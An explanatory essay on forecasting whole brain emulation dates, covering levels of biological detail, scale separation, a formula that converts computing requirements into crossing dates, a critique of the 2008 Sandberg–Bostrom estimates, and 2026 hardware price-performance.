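# From uncertainty about neural detail to probability distributions over brain emulation dates

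## Whole brain emulation and the unknown level of detail

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology in which a computer model of a particular brain reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In the version that researchers discuss most, a laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them under a microscope. Software would turn the images into an inventory of neurons, connections and their properties, and a computer would run a model built from this inventory. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists complete wiring diagrams, down to the single synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest comparable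 map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre.

Forecasting when whole brain emulation might arrive first requires estimating how much biological detail an emulation needs. Researchers can model a brain as a network of firing cells, an electrical cable system, a chemical system or a very large collection of molecules, and each finer description takes far more computing to run. Nobody knows which description is fine enough. If computing gets cheaper exponentially, a more expensive description becomes affordable years after a less expensive one, so not knowing which is needed leaves decades of uncertainty about the date.

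Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator is a program that mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains and contrast it with simulation, which matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them.

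They also give a formal version. Suppose a system with input I and state x follows a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

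Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If it were asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would most likely be made up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would hold the memory or report that there was none. The distinction also applies to a current project at Stanford, where scientists plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such training fits a model to recordings, so the result would be a simulation unless its builders also made its inner workings correspond to the brain's.

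The formal definition is too demanding if applied strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. But brains work despite their noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Whatever the emulation does would then be something the original might have done.

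Even the softer standard leaves open which inner workings have to match. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) points out that a program for playing Nintendo games on a PC has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but not its circuits or the quality of its silicon. Engineers know which details they can leave out because other engineers designed the console, but nobody designed the brain.

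### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the candidates on a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. A model's level of detail is the finest kind of component it represents. From level 4 down to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something.

| Level | Name | What a model at this level computes |
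| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Signals between whole brain regions |
| 3 | Analog network population | The time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion concentrations and currents in each segment of each neuron |
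| 6 | Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each segment |
| 7 | Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins have joined into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell those assemblies sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
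| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A spiking model (level 4) represents each neuron as a single unit. The unit adds up the signals that arrive through its synapses, and when the sum crosses a threshold, it sends out a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal. The model leaves out the cell's shape, including its thousands of branches.

A compartmental model (level 5) restores the neuron's shape. It treats the neuron as a network of electrical cables, divided into segments short enough that the voltage is nearly the same throughout each one. Under a common guideline, neighbouring segments should differ by only about 5%, which can require segments of ten micrometres or less in heavily branched neurons. The cell membrane in each segment behaves like a capacitor, and the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) behave like variable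 resistors. The computer solves the circuit's equations in small time steps. Unlike a spiking model, a compartmental model captures how a neuron's branches can combine their inputs nonlinearly, so that parts of one cell act like small networks.

Levels 6 to 10 are the molecular levels. Level 6 adds metabolites, the small molecules that cells use and produce, along with the neurotransmitters that carry signals across synapses. These chemicals can change a network's behavior without changing its wiring, for instance by shifting it from one firing pattern to another. Level 7 adds proteins and gene activity, on which long-term changes in synapses depend. Level 8 adds how the proteins assemble, and level 9 adds where in the cell the assemblies are. Level 10 represents individual molecules instead of concentrations.

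Simulating a brain in finer detail takes much more computation but tends to require less theory, because scientists understand the mechanics of molecules well but mostly don't know what a given brain region computes. In principle, a modeller with a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another could reproduce thought without understanding it. That hope makes the most detailed levels of simulation attractive despite the computation they require.

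### Scale separation

Whether a model can leave out fine-scale detail depends on scale separation, which means that fine-scale events affect coarser behaviour only through their averages. If a system has this property, a modeller can replace those events with their averages.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the laser as an example of a system with this property. Light inside a laser interacts with far too many atoms to compute individually. But when laser action begins, the strength of the light changes much more slowly than the atoms do, and the atoms adjust almost at once to the light. Physicists can therefore eliminate the atoms from the equations and use an equation for the light alone, which still predicts when the laser will switch on.

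Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulent water as a counterexample. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones, with no gap between scales below which everything could be averaged. They conclude that large-scale prediction is then impossible without simulating the whole fine scale. That is a little strong, since engineers get useful approximations by estimating the effect of the smallest eddies, but such approximations may not be good enough for an emulation.

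Scientists often rely on scale separation. Epidemic models compress most of a pathogen's biology into a reproduction number, roughly the number of people each infected person infects. According to American Scientist's *Approximating Reality*, this let epidemiologists study COVID-19 before they fully understood it. Scale separation also fails for some ordinary systems. *Separation of scales* (Bar-Yam, 2015) gives the example of a flock of birds, which needs a description more detailed than its average motion but less detailed than a record of every bird.

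The required level of detail is the coarsest level at which an emulation would still work. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ties it to the point of scale separation, where a finer model gains no fidelity and a coarser one lacks functions that matter. It is not known where this point lies in the brain. The detailed chemistry of a synapse might reduce to a simple rule for how strongly it passes signals on. If it doesn't, the separation might lie further down, between individual molecules and their concentrations.

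The available evidence does not settle how much detail an emulation needs. Stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's decisions about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. That counts against any model that averages over groups of neurons, but it does not show whether a model needs more detail than spiking models, which already represent single neurons. The evidence from synaptic chemistry is harder to interpret. Sandberg and Bostrom report that about 200 chemical species take part in changing the strength of synapses. This may not require a molecular model, because much of that network may consist of redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs, and a handful of variables per synapse could then replace it. However, the tiny spines on which many synapses sit hold so few molecules of some kinds that chance becomes important and an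 average concentration describes them poorly. Even then, it may be enough to reproduce the statistics without tracking each molecule.

The level of detail an emulation requires is a fact about brains that faster computers do not by themselves reveal. The direct way to find out is to model a small piece of nervous system at several levels and compare each model with the living tissue. If a coarse model reproduces everything that matters for function, there is a sufficient separation of scales at that level or above it, at least for that piece. Other pieces could need more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as unresolved and strictly empirical. They list specific proteins, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the details that might be necessary.

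Two possibilities complicate predicting a date. The brain might have no usable separation at any scale, in which case Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. The earliest emulations might also run at a finer level of detail than required, because their builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

### A generic brain or a particular person

Whether an emulation would "still work" depends on the standard, and Sandberg and Bostrom offer several. A *species generic* emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans, but isn't a particular person. An *individual* emulation resembles one specific brain's activity more than any other's, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The definition of whole brain emulation at the start of this section corresponds to the individual standard. Sandberg and Bostrom also list harder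 criteria, such as whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original, but largely set them aside.

The required level could differ between the two standards. To build a generic brain, modellers can fill in many details with values typical of each kind of cell. To emulate an individual's brain, they need that person's own values for every detail that affects what the person remembers or can do, and the model needs variables to store them. A spiking model can store memories if they consist entirely of which neurons connect and how strongly. But if part of a memory lies in the chemical state of a synapse, and a simple synaptic strength does not capture it, a spiking model could behave like a normal human being without reproducing the particular person. Participants at the 2007 workshop disagreed about whether level 4 or level 5 was the minimum needed to capture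 an individual.

The level of detail needed also depends on how long the emulation has to run. An emulation whose synapses never changed would be unable to form new long-term memories, but the growth of new neurons could probably be left out if it only had to function for a few days.

People who preserve brains in the hope of later revival already have to act without knowing what level of detail is needed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) notes many disagreements about how detailed a scan would have to be to preserve personal identity, and says that most people therefore favour keeping as much of the molecular structure as possible.

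### Powers of ten, waiting times and distributions

The levels require such different amounts of computing power that they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude above 10^15, or a thousand times as large. The base-10 logarithm, written log10, expresses a number in orders of magnitude, so log10 of 1,000 is 3 and log10 of 2 is about 0.3. The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Price-performance is the speed that a given sum of money buys, for example 10^16 FLOP/s for $1 million.

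A savings account shows how exponential growth turns a ratio into a waiting time. At 7% interest a year, a balance grows tenfold in about 34 years. Someone with $1,000 who needs $10,000 waits 34 years, and someone with $1,000 who needs $1 million, a thousand times the starting sum, waits 102. In general:

waiting time = years per factor of ten × log10(amount needed ÷ amount available now)

Now suppose the saver does not know whether the thing they want will cost $10,000 or $1 million. The higher price is 100 times the lower one and takes 68 years longer to reach. Small errors matter much less, since a price twice as high as expected adds only about ten years. In computing, price-performance corresponds to the balance, and the required level of detail sets the price.

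A forecast that reflects this uncertainty is a probability distribution over dates. We can picture it as a hundred equally likely scenarios, ordered by when emulation arrives. The median is the date by which emulation has arrived in half of them. The 10th percentile is the date by which it has arrived in ten, and the 90th percentile is the date by which it has arrived in ninety. The spread is the distance between two percentiles and shows how uncertain the forecast is. Sandberg, for instance, reports the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose the middle half of the scenarios.

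Some scenarios may never produce an emulation, and a conditional distribution leaves these out. If 20 of 100 scenarios never produce one, the conditional median is the date by which 40 of the other 80 have done so. The chance of an emulation by that date across all 100 scenarios is 40%.

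## Turning a level of detail into a date

The savings-account rule needs little change to give a date for brain emulation. If price-performance grows exponentially, the computing that a fixed budget buys is a rising straight line on a graph with years along the bottom and FLOP/s up the side on a logarithmic scale. The computing that a particular level of detail needs stays the same, so it is a horizontal line. The crossing date is the year in which the two lines meet. It is the earliest date that hardware allows, whether or not anyone has a scanned brain to run by then. Sandberg credits the idea of using this date to Toby Ord, a philosopher who took part in the 2007 workshop.

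### The crossing-date formula

The calculation needs five numbers:

- C, the FLOP/s that the level of detail needs
- B, the budget in dollars
- t0, a year for which the price of computing is known
- P, the FLOP/s that one dollar buys in year t0
- D, the years per factor of ten

By year t, price-performance has improved tenfold (t − t0)/D times. A dollar then buys P × 10^((t − t0)/D) FLOP/s, and the whole budget buys B times as much. At the crossing date T, this equals what the level needs:

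B × P × 10^((T − t0)/D) = C

Taking base-10 logarithms of both sides turns the multiplications into additions:

log10 B + log10 P + (T − t0)/D = log10 C

Solving for T gives the formula:

T = t0 + D × (log10 C − log10 P − log10 B)

The bracketed term is the number of orders of magnitude by which the budget falls short in year t0, and D converts them into years. If the term is negative, the budget already buys enough.

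For example, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a dollar spent on ordinary commercial computers bought about 2.3 million (10^6.4) FLOP/s in 2007, and that this figure was growing tenfold every 6.4 years. They estimate that a spiking model needs 10^18 FLOP/s. With $1 million (10^6 dollars), the shortfall in 2007 was 18 − 6.4 − 6 = 5.6 orders of magnitude. At 6.4 years per order of magnitude, closing it takes about 36 years, so the crossing date is late 2042.

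Only ratios matter in the bracket, so different changes can have the same effect on the date. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human one. If computing needs scale with synapses, a mouse emulation becomes affordable about 3D years before a human emulation at the same level of detail, which is the same shift that a thousandfold larger budget would produce. C is normally the requirement for one emulation running in real time, but Sandberg notes that a project that runs its emulation more slowly needs proportionally less computing. At a tenth of real speed, the crossing date comes D years sooner.

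### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate C by multiplying three numbers: the items the model tracks, the operations needed to update each item once, and the updates per second. Their compartmental model has 10^15 compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. Their metabolite-level model tracks 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 smaller compartments. With the same operations per update and updates per second, it needs 10^25 FLOP/s.

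They then find dates from two trends, one for commercial computers and one for supercomputers. For commercial computers they start from instructions per second per dollar, which had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. They lengthen this to 6.4 years because floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than instruction speed. For supercomputers they use 3.7 years, from the ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines. They also estimate how much working memory each level needs, and project its price using a tenfold improvement every 4.8 years. The dates below are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough, according to their tables.

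| Level | Processing needed (FLOP/s) | Commodity trend (D = 6.4) | Supercomputer trend (D = 3.7) | Memory needed (terabytes) | Date for memory alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Analog network population | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 50 | 2008 or earlier |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology (compartmental) | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
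| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 10^6 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 10^7 | 2034 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 10^8 | 2038 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 10^9 | 2043 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 |

Levels 3 to 9 range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Those fifteen orders of magnitude span 55 years on the supercomputer trend and 96 on the commodity trend. Someone who is sure that the required level is between 4 and 6 still has a range of seven orders of magnitude, which is 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the commodity trend. The slower commodity trend therefore gives later dates and a wider spread between them.

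A larger budget closes some of this gap. A project with $1 billion, a thousand times the budget in the table, would move the supercomputer dates 11.1 years earlier and the commodity dates 19.1 years earlier. Both shifts are smaller than the gap between a spiking model and a compartmental one, which is 14 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the commodity trend.

Sandberg and Bostrom say that their estimates of C are rough, and argue that exact values are unnecessary because a factor of ten adds only about five years. Their own table contains a discrepancy of this size. For the spiking model they list 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, but the table has 10^18. The difference moves the date by four to six years.

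An error about the level is usually much worse, because the levels differ in what the model has to track, not just in how efficiently it does so. Going from a spiking model to a compartmental one multiplies the computation required by 10,000, and adding metabolites multiplies it by another 1,000. The exceptions are levels 6, 7 and 8, each only a factor of ten from the next. On these estimates, someone who can't decide between the metabolome and the proteome can ignore the question when estimating the date by which hardware will be sufficient.

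The 2029 date for a metabolite-level emulation is for memory alone, and the corresponding processing dates are 2044 and 2087. Readers have nonetheless quoted 2019 and 2029 as the years in which computers would be able to run a spiking emulation and a metabolite-level one. The mistake is easy to make because 2019 appears for the spiking model in both the memory column and one of the processing columns.

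### The wrong price in the supercomputer column

The supercomputer dates also contain a mistake. They are supposed to be for $1 million, but they start from 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of Roadrunner, which was then the fastest computer in the world. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves estimate that Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so the dates are for a budget of $100 million instead.

Their appendix has a formula that does account for Roadrunner's price. For $1 million, it gives 2026 for a spiking model, 2041 for a compartmental model and 2052 for a metabolite-level model. Every date in the column should be about seven years later, because two factors of ten at 3.7 years each add 7.4 years. The gaps between levels don't change.

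### What $1 million buys in 2026

On the commodity trend, $1 million should buy about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026. On the supercomputer trend, it should buy 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s using the printed column as it stands, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s after correcting for Roadrunner's price.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is a good comparison because its speed and price are both public. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists it at 1.809 exaflops, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, on Linpack, a standard test for ranking supercomputers that solves a huge system of equations using 64-bit numbers. The contract was worth $600 million, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019), and Space.com's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* gives the same cost for the finished machine. Dividing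 the speed by the price gives 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million.

Hardware built for AI gives a wider range of answers, depending on which operations we count. NVIDIA lists its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 processors, at 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 9.4 × 10^15 with 32-bit numbers. The same rack performs 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2.5 × 10^18 with 4-bit numbers, about a thousand times its 64-bit speed. *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million per rack. Another Tom's Hardware article reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the price, this difference shifts it by little more than a year.

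The very high speeds come from circuits that multiply grids of numbers at once, at low precision. Training and running AI models consist largely of such multiplications, so manufacturers devote more and more of each chip to these circuits. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA removed many of the 64-bit units from its B300 chip to make room for 4-bit and 6-bit ones.

| Hardware and type of arithmetic | FLOP/s per $1 million |
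| --- | --- |
| El Capitan, 64-bit, memory-heavy test | 3 × 10^13 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 64-bit | 3 × 10^14 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit, Linpack | 3 × 10^15 |
| El Capitan, mixed precision | 2.8 × 10^16 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 16-bit matrix | 3.7 × 10^16 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 8-bit matrix | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 4-bit matrix | 3.2 × 10^17 |

The mixed-precision figure is based on a speed of 16.7 exaflops from Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian article on the November 2026 ranking. The Vera Rubin rack figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower.

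It isn't obvious which row applies to a brain. A compartmental model changes each voltage by a tiny amount thousands of times a second. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so most of those changes would round to nothing. A spiking model might work with coarse values for synaptic strengths, but the grid format suits it badly. Each neuron connects to only about 10,000 others out of 10^11, so a grid with a place for every possible connection would be almost all zeros. Programmers may find ways around this, but until they do, the 32-bit and 64-bit rows are the safer guide to what an emulation could use.

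Even those rows may be too optimistic. The first row of the table comes from the HPCG test, which spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory. According to TOP500, El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflops on HPCG, about 1% of its Linpack speed. A brain model with sparse, irregular connections could plausibly behave more like HPCG than like Linpack.

### How the 2008 trends did

The commodity trend did far better, and its forecast was still close after nearly two decades. It implies 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million in 2026. El Capitan delivers 1.3 times the forecast amount per $1 million, while a Vera Rubin rack delivers about half of it in 32-bit arithmetic and a seventh in 64-bit. The 2008 figures are in 2007 dollars, but correcting for inflation shifts the comparison by only a year or so.

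Under the supercomputer trend, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. In 2026, that speed would still cost about $330 million at El Capitan's price-performance. El Capitan falls short of what the printed column implies for 2026 by a factor of more than 20,000. Correcting for Roadrunner's price reduces the factor to about 250. The 2019 date is too early even if low-precision arithmetic counts, since a Vera Rubin rack's 4-bit speed is less than 10^18 FLOP/s per $1 million.

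The most likely explanation is that the 3.7-year figure measures growth in speed rather than in price-performance. Sandberg and Bostrom derived it from the speeds of the ranked machines, and they note that the ranking contains no prices. They also point out that the number of processors per machine was rising exponentially. Adding processors makes a computer faster without increasing its speed per dollar. El Capitan cost six times as much as Roadrunner, and speed per dollar rose about 290-fold between 2008 and 2025. That is 6.9 years per factor of ten, much closer to the commodity trend. Two machines are a small sample, and Roadrunner's price is approximate, but if the price were off by a factor of two, the result would change by less than a year.

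Growth in speed alone has slowed as well. TOP500 (2026) lists the Chinese machine LineShine in first place at 2.198 exaflops, about 2,100 times Roadrunner's speed. Speed has therefore grown tenfold every 5.4 years since 2008, compared with every 3.7 years before.

This affects Sandberg and Bostrom's best-known conclusion about hardware, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if compartmental models are enough. The conclusion held with years to spare on the supercomputer trend. It holds on the commodity trend only for a project with a budget of about $1 billion, whose crossing date is 2049.

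### Memory

The memory dates were also too early. In the 2008 table, 2019 is the year when $1 million buys the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking model. Tom's Hardware reports recent prices of about $8 to $16 per gigabyte for different kinds of memory chip, so that much memory now costs about $64 million to $128 million. Demand from AI companies has raised these prices, and they may fall again, but even at a tenth of the current price the memory would cost more than $1 million.

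Sandberg leaves memory out of his model because he thinks a project will very likely have enough of it many years before it has enough processing. That assumption no longer looks safe for a spiking model. A Vera Rubin rack holds up to about 75 terabytes, so a model that needs 8,000 terabytes would fill 107 racks. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic also takes 107 racks. If the model could use 8-bit matrix arithmetic, one rack would be fast enough, and the other 106 would be needed only for their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar view from existing simulations. They think the main hardware limits at the scale of mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors.

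The assumption works well at finer levels. A compartmental model needs only a little more memory than a spiking one, but 10,000 times the processing. Running it in 32-bit arithmetic would take about a million racks, though fewer than 140 could hold the data. On these estimates, processing determines the date from level 5 on.

### Current growth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, has the most recent data on price-performance. It combines the number of chips sold each quarter with their prices and peak speeds. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By the end of 2025, an average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second for $1 million. That is more than twice the figure for a Vera Rubin rack,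 partly because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the server.

This measure has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to a November 2026 update from Epoch AI. That is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or about 5.8 years per factor of ten. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or 7.5 to 4.5 years per factor of ten. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI's older *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) implies about nine years per factor of ten.

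For brain emulation the 49% may be too optimistic, because it describes the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI uses. According to Epoch AI's data, an H100 or H200, NVIDIA's leading chips of a few years ago, cost $26,000 in 2025, and the H200 does 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. So $1 million of these chips alone provides 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A Rubin chip does 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and costs $55,000 by Morgan Stanley's estimate, so $1 million buys 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. 32-bit speed per dollar therefore fell slightly from the H200 to the Rubin, while bit-operations per dollar rose about fourfold. One pair of chips doesn't establish a trend, and memory shortages have raised recent prices. But for anyone who needs 32-bit arithmetic, recent progress has been much slower than the 49% rate.

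### A running example

The remaining calculations use one example with round numbers. In 2026, $1 million buys 10^16 FLOP/s, and price-performance improves tenfold every 7 years. The example keeps the 2008 values of C for three levels: 10^18 for a spiking model, 10^22 for a compartmental model and 10^25 for a metabolite-level model. Since 10^16 is what the whole budget buys in 2026, log10 P and log10 B add up to 16, and the crossing dates are:

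- spiking: 2026 + 7 × (18 − 16) = 2040
- compartmental: 2026 + 7 × (22 − 16) = 2068
- metabolite-level: 2026 + 7 × (25 − 16) = 2089

The starting value is a compromise, about three times El Capitan's Linpack figure and eight times the 32-bit figure for a Vera Rubin rack, but only a quarter of the rack's 16-bit matrix figure. Starting from El Capitan's figure instead would make all three dates about four years later, and starting from the rack's 32-bit figure would make them six years later. If 4-bit matrix arithmetic were good enough, they would be eleven years earlier. In the worst case, a model that runs as inefficiently as the HPCG test would make them 18 years later. The most and least favourable rows of the hardware table therefore give dates about 28 years apart, as much as the gap between a spiking and a compartmental model. The choice of arithmetic is less uncertain than the level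 of detail required, though, because programmers can test it on small models today.

Seven years per factor of ten is slower than Epoch AI's central estimate of 5.8 years but within its range, and it is close to the rate of 6.9 years between Roadrunner and El Capitan. The choice of rate affects distant dates more than near ones, as an earlier check of the 2008 estimates shows. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, asked when renting enough computing power for a brain would cost $100 an hour. At 2015 prices, the three levels of detail cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour, so prices had to fall by three, seven and ten orders of magnitude. Grace assumed four years per order of magnitude and got 2027, 2043 and 2055. With seven years instead, the dates become 2036, 2064 and 2085.

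The running example's dates are within two years of the 2008 commodity dates of 2042, 2068 and 2087, partly by luck. The example starts with about four times as much computing in 2026 as the commodity trend implies but then improves a little more slowly, and the two differences roughly cancel over the rest of the century.

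## How much computing one level needs

The running example gives each level of detail a single computing requirement, such as 10^22 FLOP/s for a compartmental model. But two research groups could build compartmental models of the same brain whose computing requirements differ by a factor of several hundred. At seven years per factor of ten, that difference moves the crossing date by about two decades.

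### The 2008 compartmental figure

The 2008 figure of 10^22 FLOP/s is the product of 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per time step and 10,000 steps a second. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the number of compartments by assuming 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 compartments each. They chose 10^4 because a neuron has roughly that many synapses, which they use as a rough guide to how many compartments its shape requires.

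However, their table lists 1,000 operations per *millisecond* of simulated time, not per step. A millisecond contains ten steps, so the literal total is 10^21. This reading also fits their other figures better. They reproduce a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, in which simulating a neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion currents produce a spike, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond. They then assume that each compartment needs about as many operations as one such neuron.

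There is also a case for a higher total. For the metabolite-level model, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply by the number of state variables, the separate quantities it tracks. For the compartmental model, they multiply only by the number of compartments, although each compartment has ten state variables. Counting state variables there too would give 10^23. In the running example, the crossing date is 2061 at 10^21, 2068 at 10^22 and 2075 at 10^23.

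### Counting operations

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost with a method that Skocik and Long published in 2014. They take the equations for a neuron or synapse and count the arithmetic operations needed to advance them by one time step. Then they multiply by the number of steps per second and the number of neurons or synapses in the brain:

C = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

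The simplest spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, shows how the counting works. Its voltage v drifts back towards a resting value v_rest while inputs J push it up or down:

new v = v + k × (v_rest − v + J)

Here k is a constant that depends on the length of the step. The update takes one subtraction, two additions and one multiplication. Checking whether v has crossed the firing threshold brings the total to five operations, the same as Izhikevich's figure for one millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs far more operations because it has an equation for each set of ion-channel gates, and those equations contain exponentials, which take many operations to evaluate.

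Zanichelli and colleagues apply the method to two scenarios. The simpler one combines integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses that give the same brief pulse of current after every spike. The more detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which use temporarily weakens or strengthens a synapse as its supply of neurotransmitter runs down and recovers.

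For the detailed scenario, the data files that accompany their report list 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or eight operations per synapse per step. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the human totals are:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98% of the computing, so the total is also about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) rounds the human requirement to 10^19 FLOP/s on a summary page, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

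They conclude that a human emulation of this kind is within reach of a system like Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which can theoretically reach 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That speed relies on the chips' matrix circuits, which are poorly suited to a brain's sparse connections. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same chips reach about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half of what the model needs.

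### Where the factor of 700 comes from

The 2008 figure of 10^22 is about 700 times the figure for the detailed 2025 scenario, although both are for compartmental models. With the lower figure, the crossing date in the running example is 2048 instead of 2068. Nearly all of the computing in each estimate goes to a very large number of small items, compartments in 2008 and synapses in 2025, so we can compare the estimates item by item.

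| Source of the difference | 2008 | 2025 | Factor | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | 10^15 compartments | 1.7 × 10^14 synapses | 6 | 5 |
| Operations per item per millisecond | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Counting operations per millisecond as operations per step | Yes | No | 10 | 7 |

Only the middle row reflects a disagreement about how to model a brain. The 2008 model has roughly one compartment for every synapse, each with its own ion-channel equations. In the 2025 scenario, each neuron has five compartments, and each synapse is a short rule attached to one of them. The number of items is partly a question of fact, and reliable counts of the brain's synapses are hard to get. Wang and Aimone (2024) still use 10^15 synapses in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* and call it a conservative estimate.

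### Compartments and time steps

Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body, but warn that a highly detailed model could need hundreds. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly cite a 2006 review, according to which models with few compartments can do most of the computation known to matter biologically, except perhaps for some nonlinear processing in the branches.

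In the 2025 scenario, adding compartments raises the total only slightly at first because synapses need much more computing than neurons. Going from five compartments per neuron to 100 raises the total from 1.4 × 10^19 to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At around 230 compartments, neurons need as much computing as synapses, and beyond that the total grows almost in proportion to the number of compartments. With 10,000 compartments it reaches 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the literal reading of the 2008 table. Wang and Aimone also expect that neurons could need more computing than synapses once models include learning and realistic branches.

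At every level, halving the time step doubles the computing needed if the model updates everything at every step, and that adds two years to the projected emulation date. Sandberg and Bostrom use steps of one millisecond for a spiking model and 0.1 milliseconds for a compartmental one. With a 0.1-millisecond step, the inputs they list for a spiking model would multiply to 10^20 FLOP/s, seven times as much as in the 2025 compartmental scenario.

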